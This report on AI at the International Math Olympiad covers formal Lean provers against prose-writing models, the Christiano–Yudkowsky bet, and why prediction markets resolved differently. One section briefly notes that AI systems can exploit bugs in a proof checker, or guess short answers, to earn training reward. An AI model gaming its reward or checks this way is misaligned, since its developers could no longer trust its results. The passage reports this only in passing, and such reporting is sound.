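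Systems that were both open and formal existed by July 2025. Jason Rute, who follows AI theorem proving closely, noted in Myers's thread that anyone could run open Lean provers such as Goedel-Prover-V2 on the new IMO problems. He expected that nobody would, because doing it properly was expensive and complicated. Researchers usually tested these provers with the answer already in the problem statement. Kimina-Prover was an exception, as its developers had also trained it to fill in the answer. None of these provers has a known gold-medal score under the challenge's conditions.

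### The argument of July 2025

The announcement of Google DeepMind's 35 points started an argument about whether the rules still mattered. In *gdm claims gold medal* (Thaman, 2025), Kunvar Thaman called the result impressive but thought it could not qualify because the model was proprietary. Junyan Xu added that the model had not used Lean, and called the challenge "sort of dead". The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, a separate competition that had gone ahead, did not provide formal problems.

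A participant posting as Ad Astra wanted the committee to relax both requirements. They argued that the aim had been a result others could verify and reproduce, and that the IMO had already verified the solutions. Google DeepMind was also going to let some mathematicians try the model. This only partly meets that aim, because IMO coordinators can confirm that a proof is correct, as the kernel would, but that does not let anyone rerun the system to see whether it produces the proof again.

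Eric Wieser, who had worked on AlphaProof, doubted that anyone was claiming to have met the conditions. Mario Carneiro found it funny that Google DeepMind was presenting the lack of formal methods as an advantage. Wieser replied that the Lean community was "quite biased" and that the wider public saw the Lean requirement as "a weird restriction". Thaman objected that nobody could waive agreed criteria after the event, although the committee had only proposed these.

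Buzzard then replied, as a member of that committee, that the intent had been "absolutely to demand" interactive theorem provers (proof assistants such as Lean) and open-source methods. This makes it hard to argue that a private model writing in prose met the spirit of the challenge, however good its mathematics. Selsam and the committee seem to have made no later statement that completes the rules, relaxes them or declares a winner.

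## Were formal provers expected to reach gold first, and why did they not?

Many people who followed the field expected formal provers to reach gold first, though few gave a probability. Instead, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold cutoff first, in July 2025, with proofs written in prose. Harmonic announced Lean proofs of the same five problems nine days after OpenAI's result. The people who backed Lean had a good argument, because a program can check a formal proof and no program could yet grade a prose one reliably. They overestimated how long the lack of a reliable grader would hold prose models back.

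### Who expected it

OpenAI itself once worked on formal proving. *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes its Lean prover, which solved 41.2% of a set of competition problems, against a previous best of 29.3%. Formal mathematics appealed to OpenAI because a program can check whether a proof is correct, just as it can check whether a player has won a game. The company hoped to encourage work on the IMO Grand Challenge, but admitted that its models were "still very far from best-student performance". OpenAI found the formal method promising, but the post contains no prediction that formal provers would reach gold before systems that write proofs in prose.

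AlphaProof's result in July 2024 made Lean the favorite. A year later, Jason Rute recalled in a Lean forum thread, *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (Asher, 2025), that Lean had been "the first and at the time only way to do well on the IMO".

In *Proof or Bluff*, another forum thread from April 2025, the mathematician Floris van Doorn (2025) argued that complicated mathematical reasoning needs a trusted verifier such as Lean. Kevin Buzzard agreed that AI would need one to get past its current level. Oliver Nash also favored proof checkers but warned against dismissing language models, and van Doorn conceded that new techniques might make those models much better. The forum is for Lean users, so these three are not a neutral sample.

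Some Manifold traders thought the same. The market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* accepted both formal and informal proofs, but one trader there wrote that the best systems for proofs seemed to be ones like AlphaProof. In another market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a trader who had seen OpenAI's o3 models fail at olympiad problems was thinking "more AlphaProof than o4". Others in that market disagreed, including one who had concluded from OpenAI's first reasoning model that AI needed no special mathematical training, only more time on hard problems. The comments are undated, but most discuss models from early 2025.

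Epoch AI published the clearest numerical forecast shortly before the 2025 contest. It gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released a result. It put the chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, enough for bronze or silver, at 60%. It gave a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or 6, usually the hardest, or find a truly creative solution. Epoch AI gave no separate figure for a language model winning gold, but solving five of the six problems requires solving 3 or 6, so the forecast implied at most a 5% chance that a language model would fully solve five.

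In *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, Andy Jiang predicted on June 28, 2025 that Google's internal model would score at least 30 and that the best general language models would score 8 to 21. Both predictions were right, as Google DeepMind scored 35 and the best public model averaged about 13. But Jiang based his prediction for Google on its near-gold result in 2024, which came from AlphaProof, while the 35 came from Gemini.

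It is hard to say how many people expected formal provers to reach gold first, because nobody seems to have surveyed the question. Gadgil wrote in *AI for Mathematics* (July 2025) that "most people expect" mathematical AI to include something besides language models, such as Lean. That expectation was about research, and a system can include Lean without being the first to win gold.

### The case for a checker

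A prover with a proof checker can succeed even if almost all its attempts fail. If one attempt in 1,000 produces a correct proof, the chance of at least one success in 3,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, and Lean will identify the proof that works. A model that writes proofs in prose with the same success rate would also produce about three correct ones, but somebody would have to find them among 2,997 wrong ones. A Manifold trader made the same point about the contest, arguing that a formal system could make a billion attempts but an informal one would get only one because nobody would grade ten.

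The checker also helps with training. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's post, Polu, Han and colleagues had a model search for proofs, retrained it on the ones Lean accepted, and repeated the process. They tried this on computer-generated inequalities of increasing difficulty. Of the 800 in the hardest group, the model solved six with retraining and none by repeated search alone. It had never seen a worked proof at that level, and no human had to write or mark the six it found.

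The signal is not quite perfect in practice, because AI systems can discover bugs in the checking process during training, as Joseph Myers pointed out in Jiang's thread. But it was still much better than the signal prose models had. Their developers relied on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and mostly used problems with short answers that a program could check against the correct one. A model can earn that reward by guessing, and Buzzard, citing the mathematician Daniel Litt, noted that guessing a number can be much easier than proving it correct.

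### The USA olympiad test

In March 2025, a test of proof writing seemed to settle the matter in Lean's favor. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the six problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has the same format as the IMO, within hours of their release. Each model tried every problem four times. Two judges marked each problem, from a panel of four who had all been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one.

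The first six models all scored below 5%. Their most common fault was bad logic. They also dismissed essential steps as trivial, or assumed that a pattern found in a few small cases always held. On a problem that asked for all the whole numbers with a certain property, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number has it, but gave 2 as the final answer. Petrov and colleagues blamed this on training that had taught models to put one short answer in a box.

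The models were just as bad at grading. The table gives average scores out of 42 for some of the eleven models that Petrov and colleagues eventually tested. The human judges' scores come first, followed by those from two OpenAI models that had a marking scheme and a correct solution.

| Model that wrote the proofs | Human judges | o4-mini as judge | o3-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
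| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

The human judges gave o3-mini's proofs less than one point, while o3-mini itself gave them 19.5. A developer who used o3-mini as a judge in training would have rewarded wrong proofs. The newer o4-mini's marks were closer to the human judges' marks, but it favored answers from OpenAI's models.

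The table also shows how quickly the first results went out of date. By April 2 Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored about 25%. A Manifold trader hinted that the problems, which had been public for two weeks, might have been in its training data, but Petrov and colleagues count it among the models available before the problems were released. In May Google announced that Gemini's Deep Think mode had solved problem 2, which none of the eleven models in the study had solved. Newer models had thus already scored several times higher than the "under 5%" that some forecasters were still quoting in June.

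### How prose models got there first

OpenAI's team worked on the problem of grading. The three-person team took two months, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, and applied reinforcement learning to tasks that are hard to verify instead of using formal tools. Two members, Alexander Wei and Sheryl Hsu, spoke to Scientific American for *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). Hsu gave much of the credit to being able to grade outputs that are not single answers and to letting the model work for hours instead of minutes, but neither she nor Wei explained how the grading worked.

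The model also gave no answer to problem 6, which it could not solve. By contrast, the models that Petrov and colleagues tested in the spring had almost always presented their wrong proofs as complete.

Running many attempts in parallel helped too. Google DeepMind's model explored several solutions at once. Epoch AI reported in August that MathArena had a public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write 32 solutions to each IMO problem and judge them against each other in a knockout tournament. MathArena said this raised scores significantly, but they stayed below bronze. A professor at UCLA reported getting all five solutions from the same model with no extra training, only software to organize its attempts. That test came after the contest, and nobody had confirmed it by August.

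An imperfect judge is enough for this to work if the model is already fairly good. Suppose a judge accepts every correct proof and 5% of wrong ones. If one attempt in ten is correct, about 69% of the proofs it accepts will be correct. If only one in 1,000 is correct, the figure drops to about 2%. A moderately reliable judge is useful on problems that a model can nearly solve and almost useless on very hard ones, where Lean's exact check matters most. The 2025 contest fits this pattern because five of its problems were fairly easy by IMO standards.

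Lean may have contributed to the prose results. One forum participant noticed AlphaProof researchers in the acknowledgements for Google DeepMind's result and wondered whether Lean had helped train a model to judge prose proofs. Epoch AI had already thought it plausible that Deep Think learned partly from data generated by AlphaProof. Google DeepMind's announcement does not settle the question.

Formal provers needed an extra step because someone had to state each problem in Lean, which is especially hard in combinatorics. Problem 5 of the 2024 IMO asks how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a grid with hidden monsters. In Lean, the snail's strategy has to be a function that takes everything learned so far and returns the next path, and the statement must also define what it means for a strategy to guarantee success. *AlphaProof and the IMO*, a blog post from before the 2025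 contest, reports that Google DeepMind's staff needed more than a day to write the statement, and AlphaProof then made no progress on it.

The same weakness may have kept ByteDance's Seed-Prover from a gold-medal score in 2025. ByteDance Seed (2025) reports full marks on problems 2 to 5 but only two points on problem 1, the easiest for humans, a combinatorics problem about covering a triangle of points with lines. A person can see that removing a line along one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. The prose models needed paragraphs of algebra to show this, but they solved the problem in time. Combinatorics was hard outside Lean too, since the prose models also failed to solve problem 6.

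Lean's library also still lacked definitions needed for some geometry problems, as Myers noted in June 2025. Buzzard argues in *Accelerating mathematics* that missing definitions are holding the whole area back, but this matters much more for modern research than for the school-level material of the IMO. The greater handicap at the olympiad was probably a shortage of Lean code to learn from, which Buzzard had mentioned in April 2025.

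The companies' priorities also mattered. Wei wanted methods that would work outside mathematics too, which is a reason to avoid a system that only writes Lean. Google DeepMind announced no 2025 score for AlphaProof, the favorite. Patrick Massot had reported in June that the AlphaProof team did not want to compete, because a gold would surprise nobody and anything less would look like a failure, though he added that this could be a bluff.

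### How large was the miss?

The gap between the announcements was small. OpenAI announced its result on July 19, Google DeepMind on July 21, ByteDance on July 23 and Harmonic on July 28. Even the nine days between OpenAI and Harmonic are weak evidence of which system finished first. According to Myers, IMO coordinators generally thought companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony before announcing results. Harmonic announced after that week, while OpenAI announced before the closing party.

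The time the systems needed is a better comparison. Their developers say both prose models kept to the students' time limit, while Seed-Prover ran for days and Harmonic published no time for Aristotle. The prose models therefore did clearly better under contest conditions, although both methods solved the same five problems that month if time is ignored.

Formal provers had also come within a point of gold a year earlier, but they took longer than students are allowed. In Jiang's thread, Ralph Furman called that result "morally" gold because a student with four full solutions would surely get another mark on the other problems. Myers disagreed because partial marks on the hardest problems are hard to get.

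The forecasts for language models were much further off. Epoch AI had given 5% to an outcome that included a language model solving problem 3, and two language models did. Its 70% forecast for AlphaProof could not be checked because Google released no result. Aristotle's five Lean proofs suggest that this optimism about formal provers was reasonable, so the main mistake was to underestimate language models that write proofs in prose.

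Epoch AI argued in August that the contest had not shown language models catching up with AlphaProof. On a difficulty scale devised by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, the five solved problems were rated from 5 to 25 and the unsolved one was rated 50. The hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. This is a fair objection to treating the two gold-medal scores as proof that prose models were better at mathematics. But the expectation that formal provers would reach gold first was still wrong, because a gold medal depends on points and not on the difficulty of one problem.

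AxiomProver's perfect score in 2026 supports the claim that a prover with a checker can master the olympiad. Results in 2025 had already disproved the stronger claim that AI needs a checker to do so. AxiomProver's result came too late for Lean to be first, and because no time was published, it is not evidence that Lean is faster.

The two approaches have also become harder to separate, since AxiomProver and Aristotle both work with ordinary prose as well as Lean. Rute noted in July 2025 that the newest open Lean provers used much the same methods as general language models. *AlphaProof and the IMO* leaned towards specialized systems if budgets were equal, but it also warned against treating the two as rivals, since a formal prover could contain a general reasoning model.

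## Who won the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet on olympiad gold?

Eliezer Yudkowsky won the bet. He had put the chance of an AI reaching a gold-medal score by 2025 at 16% or more, while Paul Christiano had put it at 8%. Christiano later confirmed that an AI had done so. He had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and none did, as he had predicted. They staked a measured amount of credit as forecasters rather than money.

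### The disagreement behind the bet

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Christiano helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback. They had long disagreed about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected a fairly smooth rise that would show up in the economy before AI far surpassed people. Yudkowsky thought abrupt jumps were more likely and the path was harder to predict. In late 2021 they looked for a question they disagreed on and would soon know the answer to.

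Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to find a bet. Yudkowsky named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, or somebody spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

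In November 2021, the forecasting site Metaculus showed about an 8% chance that an AI would meet the IMO Grand Challenge by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky doubled that to "at least 16%". Christiano began at 4%, then went through the ten olympiads from 2011 to 2020 and imagined how a very impressive automated prover would have done. Gold looked unlikely in four of those years, tough but possible in another four, and possible in two. He raised his estimate for gold to 8% and kept 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem.

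Prompted by OpenAI's post about its Lean prover, Christiano set out the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). An AI built before the contest had to win gold at one of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025, within the time limits of the Grand Challenge. Neither wanted to require the system to be open source, and Christiano later clarified that he would accept proofs in ordinary prose. The results of July 2025 could therefore settle this bet without meeting the Grand Challenge.

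### Why Christiano said 8%

Christiano had been at the IMO in 2008. He thought its hardest problems, especially the ones that fit no standard pattern, would be very hard for machines. He was less sure that winning gold would be, because an AI might do it without solving any of those problems.

Some olympiad problems are hard for people but can be solved by brute force. To take a very easy example, a² + b² is never less than 2ab, because the difference, a² − 2ab + b², equals (a − b)², and a square is never negative. A program can search for such a rewriting without any insight. One commenter on Christiano's post thought that this technique might solve problem 3 of the 2005 IMO in a single line. A program can also turn many geometry problems into equations and solve them by calculation.

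A system with a few such methods would need an exam that happened to suit them, but it would have four exams to try, and in some years four full solutions are enough for gold. Most of Christiano's 8% came from the chance that one of the four exams would be easy for a machine.

Another commenter, who had served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a harder contest, thought an AI was much more likely to win gold than to solve the hardest problem. They argued that a specialized AI might score 35 on the 2015 paper without coming close to solving problem 6, which was in combinatorics. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's systems scored 35 in 2025 without solving problem 6, though they were general language models and not a set of special methods. The commenter who had brought up the 2005 problem would have bet that an AI was more likely to solve the hardest problem than to win gold, which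 turned out to be wrong.

The AI systems were lucky in the problems they got in 2025. In comments on Manifold before the contest, Christiano recalled that his main concern had instead been a more traditional theorem prover winning gold in a year when the cutoff was 28 or lower. The cutoff stayed above 28 every year from 2022 to 2025. But more than 15% of contestants solved problem 3 in 2025, the highest share for any problem 3 in ten years, according to a post by Greg Burnham quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. A commenter in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), a discussion thread, calculated from a chart of difficulty ratings that no IMO in 20 years had included five problems that easy.

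### One bit of credit

Christiano measured the stake in bits, as the gap between the two men's logarithmic penalties:

- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit.
- If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about 0.13 bits.

These unequal stakes were fair to both, because each man could expect to gain on average by his own probabilities. Yudkowsky's expected gain was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits, and Christiano's was 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits.

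Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than one bit for a win and asked him to publish a higher probability in advance if so. With a forecast of 32%, Yudkowsky would have gained 2 bits if an AI won gold, but lost about 0.44 bits if none did, over three times what he would have lost at 16%. Christiano emailed Yudkowsky and then treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

One bit is a large reward for one event. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If Christiano had won, they would have given him only 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky. A commenter thought these factors were far too large and suggested about 1.05 and 1.005 instead. A factor of 1.05 is 0.07 bits, a fourteenth of the one bit Christiano had offered.

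Christiano largely agreed and moved the claim about weights to a footnote. Each man had thought about the olympiad for only a few hours, so either could have a sound theory of AI and still make a poor guess about one contest. Christiano had already written that the bet was mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for theorem proving, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. The objection seems right, because the formula correctly compares 8% with 16% but doesn't account for how loosely those numbers followed from the two men's views on the speed of AI progress.

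The one-bit gap between Yudkowsky's and Christiano's penalties doesn't measure how good either forecast was. Yudkowsky won, but he had given gold only a 16% chance, or odds of about five to one against. His penalty was log₂(1/0.16), about 2.6 bits, and Christiano's was 3.6. A commenter who had posted 30% under the bet lost only 1.7 bits, and anyone who had said 50% would have lost 1.

### The hardest problem

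Christiano would have preferred to choose the hardest problem after seeing each exam, but he committed to a rule in advance. He would count problem 6 as the hardest unless it was geometry, or unless problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. In either case, he would count problem 3 as the hardest.

The second exception applied in 2024 because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. The rule therefore selects problem 3, which AlphaProof did not solve. AlphaProof's result did not count as the 4% event, even though it solved problem 6, the hardest for students that year.

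This matters because Christiano wanted to test machines on problems that resist standard methods. Problem 6 asked about functions that satisfy a given equation, a type he had listed among those likely to be easier for a machine. One Manifold trader thought the AI had "arguably got lucky" with it. The forecast also assumed that the AI would have the same time limit as the students, which Google DeepMind's system exceeded.

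In 2025 problem 6 was a combinatorics problem, so neither exception applied and the rule selected it. Neither OpenAI's model nor Google DeepMind's solved it, and no AI is known to have solved the selected problem in 2022 or 2023. Christiano had given this outcome a 96% probability, so he lost only 0.06 bits under logarithmic scoring. He gained no credit against Yudkowsky, who never gave a probability for the hardest problem. The outcome would have been different if the forecast had covered one more year, because several systems solved all six problems in 2026.

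Christiano had published separate probabilities for an AI winning gold and for an AI solving the hardest problem, and Yudkowsky took the other side only on gold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* that the bet's result was "not super clear cut" because Christiano had mostly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Christiano was indeed more confident about that forecast, but it was not part of the bet.

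### The market on the bet

A Manifold user named Austin opened a market on the bet soon after Christiano's post. The market would resolve yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. The table shows how the price moved.

| When | Price of yes | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 58%, then 40% | One trader bet the price down |
| July 2024 | 69% | Google DeepMind announced 28 points, one short of gold |
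| January 2025 | 85% | OpenAI had recently announced o3, a reasoning model |
| February 2025 | 91% | Google DeepMind published details of AlphaGeometry 2 |
| July 12, 2025 | 45% | The contest was three days away |
| After July 19, 2025 | 93% | OpenAI announced 35 points |

Even at 40%, the price in 2022 was far above both men's forecasts, though it may have been a poor estimate. The trader who pushed it down thought 58% was far too high but complained that the bet would tie up their money for years. Austin agreed that long markets have this problem and suggested small interest-free loans as one remedy.

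The fall from 91% to 45% is harder to explain. Traders had posted the language models' poor USA Mathematical Olympiad scores in the comments, and there had been little news of AlphaProof for months. The market's forecast was less accurate after five months of extra news. A forecaster who copied the February price would have lost 0.14 bits, and one who copied the July 12 price would have lost 1.15.

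Traders also worried about the rules. Yudkowsky had written of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano had required an AI built before the olympiad it entered. Under Yudkowsky's wording, a company could perhaps have waited until December and tried the July problems with a newer model, which might have seen the solutions in its training data. Austin said in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that the end of 2025 remained the deadline and that either man's word would be enough, even if the two disagreed. Manifold had also offered a sweepstakes version of the market but cancelled it in December 2024 because, according to a reply in the comments, the criteria were not good enough for one.

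Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted his conditions for conceding, which appear in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to solve enough problems completely, without relying on partial credit, and spend no more than 4.5 hours on each day's paper. Its developer had to choose the software and settings before July 15, and could not make a hundred attempts and report the best. Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He would also give a company the benefit of the doubt about late adjustments if its attempt came within a week of the contest.

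Christiano would have given a 10% probability to a version that allowed attempts on the 2025 paper until the end of the year. At that probability, Yudkowsky's win would have been worth log₂(16/10), or 0.68 bits. The later deadline turned out not to matter, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced five complete solutions within five days of the second paper, and both said their models had kept to the time limit. If the companies' accounts are accurate, their results met Christiano's conditions.

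A later comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reports that the market resolved yes, "with Paul confirming". Yudkowsky had told traders that spring that he expected to work out with Christiano how the debate had settled, and hoped they would write it up. They do not seem to have published a joint account. Another commenter said they had lost track of which views of AI had produced the disagreement.

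### The $500 bet with Michael Vassar

In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, azsantosk (2023) described betting on the same event at even odds against Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. Betting on gold at those odds made sense only for someone who thought it more likely than not. If the probability had been Yudkowsky's published 16%, the bet would have lost $340 on average.

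The conditions followed a Metaculus question, except that the AI could be closed source. The AI had to earn the equivalent of a gold medal on the most recent IMO, so an older exam whose solutions were already in the training data would not count. Mowshowitz agreed to decide the result if the two bettors could not.

azsantosk reasoned that existing models already had good mathematical intuition but searched badly. They wrote out one attempt from start to finish and, if it failed, threw it away and began again. Better search, combined with a way to check proofs, would let a model improve by practicing on its own. AlphaProof's 2024 result fits this account closely, though the gold itself went to models that worked without a proof checker.

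After the 2024 result, azsantosk wrote that winning now seemed very likely. A July 19, 2025 update to *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* noted OpenAI's announcement. On the stated terms, azsantosk won, but there is no public record that Vassar conceded or paid, or that Mowshowitz had to rule.

### What Christiano said about his timelines

In 2022 Christiano wrote that if an AI won gold, his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, might rise from 25% to 40%. His probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's power, might rise from 30% to 50%. He said he would change his mind somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

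A commenter on azsantosk's post, evidently Christiano, went further in 2023, predicting that if an AI won gold that year, transformative AI would probably follow well before 2030. The commenter thought olympiad problems were easier than real research but not very far from it. They expected a serious effort to collect suitable training data, plus 1,000 to 10,000 times more computing power or equally large improvements in algorithms, to close the gap. A reader asked how this fitted with the earlier figure of 40% by 2040.

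Christiano does not appear to have published new figures for 2040 or for a hard takeoff when he confirmed the result. Many other people's estimates were already higher than his 40%. Mowshowitz wrote in July 2025 that some now gave a 40% probability for dates like 2029.

Christiano explained his low forecast shortly before the 2025 contest. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in his own area, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the forecast Yudkowsky most disagreed with. But he attributed most of the error to AI progress, because public progress in mathematics had been "near the 90th percentile" of what he expected. The gold that followed is consistent with this, since his 8% forecast for 2025 implies that gold by then required progress at about the 92nd percentile.

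## Why did prediction markets disagree on whether AI had won gold?

The markets had almost the same title but covered different events. On Polymarket, where people bet real money, Yes shares in "AI wins IMO gold medal in 2025?" ended up nearly worthless, months after OpenAI and Google DeepMind had announced gold-medal scores. A small Manifold market resolved yes. Polymarket's rules depended on two projects that reward only AI systems open to the public, and neither project had declared a winner.

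### The Polymarket contracts

Under the rules, the contract would resolve Yes "if any AI gets a gold medal in the International Math Olympiad" by the end of 2025. The rules listed two resolution sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO Prize). The contract would resolve Yes if either source showed before the deadline that an AI had won "the challenge/prize".

Traders could treat the two sources as places to look for news, in which case the July scores might count, or as judges, in which case nothing counted until one of them announced a winner. Traders who read the question very literally could also object that no AI can get a medal, because the IMO gives medals only to students.

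The final price matched the strict reading. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, lists 929 traders and about $1 million in volume. In the last trades, around January 2026, Yes cost 0.1 cents. One trader paid $99.90 for No shares that could return at most $100, which makes sense only if No was practically certain. There seems to be no public ruling or record of a formal dispute, so the price is the best evidence that the contract settled as No. No was the better answer under the rules, although the title suggested Yes.

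Kalshi, another real-money exchange, had a smaller contract with the same problem, *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* Its outcome depended on the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the AIMO Prize. Yes cost about 30 cents in spring 2025. A trader on Manifold noticed that real-money markets were at 30% while Manifold's market on the 2025 contest was at 70%. Another guessed that the real-money markets were about open-source AI.

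That guess explains the gap better than the idea that people are more careful with real money. Suppose Manifold had paid in dollars, and a trader had bought Yes on Kalshi and No on Manifold for 30 cents each. If both markets had been about the same event, exactly one share would have paid a dollar, guaranteeing a profit of 40 cents. But if a private model reached the gold cutoff, the No share on Manifold would lose, and under a strict reading of Kalshi's rules the Yes share there would lose too, so the trader would lose all 60 cents.

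Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* opened in November 2025 with the same rules except for the year. In April and May 2026, according to Struct, Yes mostly traded between 57 and 82 cents. After several systems scored a perfect 42 that July, the price was only 15 to 22 cents. Before the contest, many traders were probably betting on the score, or on an open model winning the AIMO Prize. Neither source had announced a winner afterward, despite the perfect scores.

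These prices reflect very little trading. Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* shows 99 traders and $6,000 in volume in June, and total volume was still only about $10,000 after the contest. The contract runs until December 31, 2026, so an announcement from either source could still make it resolve to yes.

### The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

XTX Markets created the $10 million AIMO Prize in November 2023. According to XTX Markets' *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches*, $5 million would go to the first publicly shared AI model to enter an approved competition and perform as well as an IMO gold medalist. The other $5 million was for progress prizes.

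AIMO Prize's *About the Prize* requires models to receive the problems in the same format as human contestants and to write solutions that experts can grade by normal olympiad standards. The Grand Challenge required both problems and proofs to be in Lean. Polymarket had therefore combined two projects with different tasks. An AI could win either one only if its developer made it public.

A company with a closed model could not win the AIMO grand prize. It had to enter an approved competition, rather than test its model privately on the IMO problems, and follow the prize's sharing rules. For the 2024 progress prize, AIMO Prize required winners to publish their code, methods, data and model parameters. To win the $5 million grand prize, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would have had to release a leading model publicly.

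AIMO entrants had to follow the sharing rules only by the time they received the prize, whereas the Grand Challenge called for the system to be public before the exam. DeepSeekMath-V2 had open weights and a reported gold-medal score by November 2025, but it did not qualify because DeepSeek had tested it in-house rather than in an approved competition.

Jason Rute had foreseen the problem on the day the prize came up on Lean's forum. In the thread *AI Math Olympiad Prize*, started by David Renshaw (2023), Rute imagined a technology company winning gold with a model that "doesn't count" because it is proprietary, and other teams rushing to reproduce the result in public the next year. Renshaw thought that would be a good outcome. This is close to what happened, although DeepSeek took only four months and did not get the $5 million.

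The first progress competition set 50 problems and reserved most of its $1.048 million for a team that solved at least 47. By December 2025, open models had solved 38 of 50 problems in the third competition, according to *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025), a forum thread. Over 4,000 teams took part in 2026 and won over $2.5 million, according to NII's *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026). The $5 million grand prize seems to be still unclaimed, since that total is too small to include it.

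Forecasters who read the prize's rules had reason to be cautious. In July 2025, Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) showed a 17% chance for 2025 and 32% for 2026. At some point, Manifold's *Will the AIMO (Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad) Grand Prize be won* showed a 52% chance of a win before 2026. Because the Grand Challenge committee was inactive, these forecasts were more relevant to Polymarket's contracts than any estimate of how well AI would do at the olympiad.

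### How one clause changed the answer

Manifold's main market on the 2025 contest accepted both informal and formal proofs. The AI did not have to be public, but it had to work within the students' time limit, without the internet or earlier access to the problems. Reliable publications had to report the result by August 20. Shortly before the contest, the market put the probability of an AI winning gold at only 38%. The July results fit these rules if the companies described their tests accurately.

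Another market, Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), covered only systems that people outside the company could use before the contest. Access for outside safety testers would be enough, but a purely internal system such as AlphaProof would not count. The market's creator, Lovre, resolved it as no on July 29, citing MathArena's tests, in which no public model came close to gold.

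One trader objected that researchers had since got gold-level solutions from a public model, and that others needed time to try clever prompts. Lovre replied that those researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. Anyone who knows the solutions can put some of that knowledge into a prompt, and in the extreme case a model could "solve" all six problems because the prompt contained the answers.

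Lovre also proposed a test of the objection. If somebody found a prompt that got a current model to gold on the 2025 problems, and the same model and prompt reached gold or close to it in 2026, Lovre would pay Yes bettors twice what they would have won. The test would be fair because a prompt written before the 2026 exam could not contain hints about its problems.

Manifold's *Will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on IMO before 2026?* had a later deadline, and DeepSeek's November release was a strong candidate to meet its terms. The market allowed tests on a past exam if the exam's problems had not been in the model's training data. After DeepSeek's result, the price stood at 91%. The market's creator, Jacob Pfau, thought the result would very likely count unless DeepSeek had generated practice problems based on the 2025 exam.

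Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* had the loosest rules, requiring only that an AI "win Gold" before the end of 2025. Its creator accepted the July scores. The table compares these markets with Polymarket's contract and Metaculus question 6728, which is about open-source AI.

| Question | Access required | Did the private models' July scores count? | Outcome or last known state |
|---|---|---|---|
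| Polymarket contract for 2025 | Public, under the rules of both named projects | No, on the strict reading | Yes at 0.1 cents |
| Manifold, informal or formal proofs | None | Yes, if the companies' accounts are accurate | July results fit the rules |
| Manifold, public before the contest | Some outsiders can use it beforehand | No | Resolved no |
| Manifold, public language model before 2026 | Public by the deadline, weights may be closed | No | 91% after DeepSeek's release |
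| Manifold, gold at "this Olympiad" | None | Yes | Resolved yes |
| Metaculus 6728 | Open source | No | Open in November 2025 |

Even "open source" can mean different things. Manifold's *Open-Source AI model gets perfect IMO 2026 score?* required open weights but allowed private software around the model, such as a program that organizes repeated attempts. To qualify, RedNote had to release the weights of the model that scored 42, but not its drafting and checking software. It released a related version of the model in August, after the market's July 31 closing date.

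### The open-source question on Metaculus

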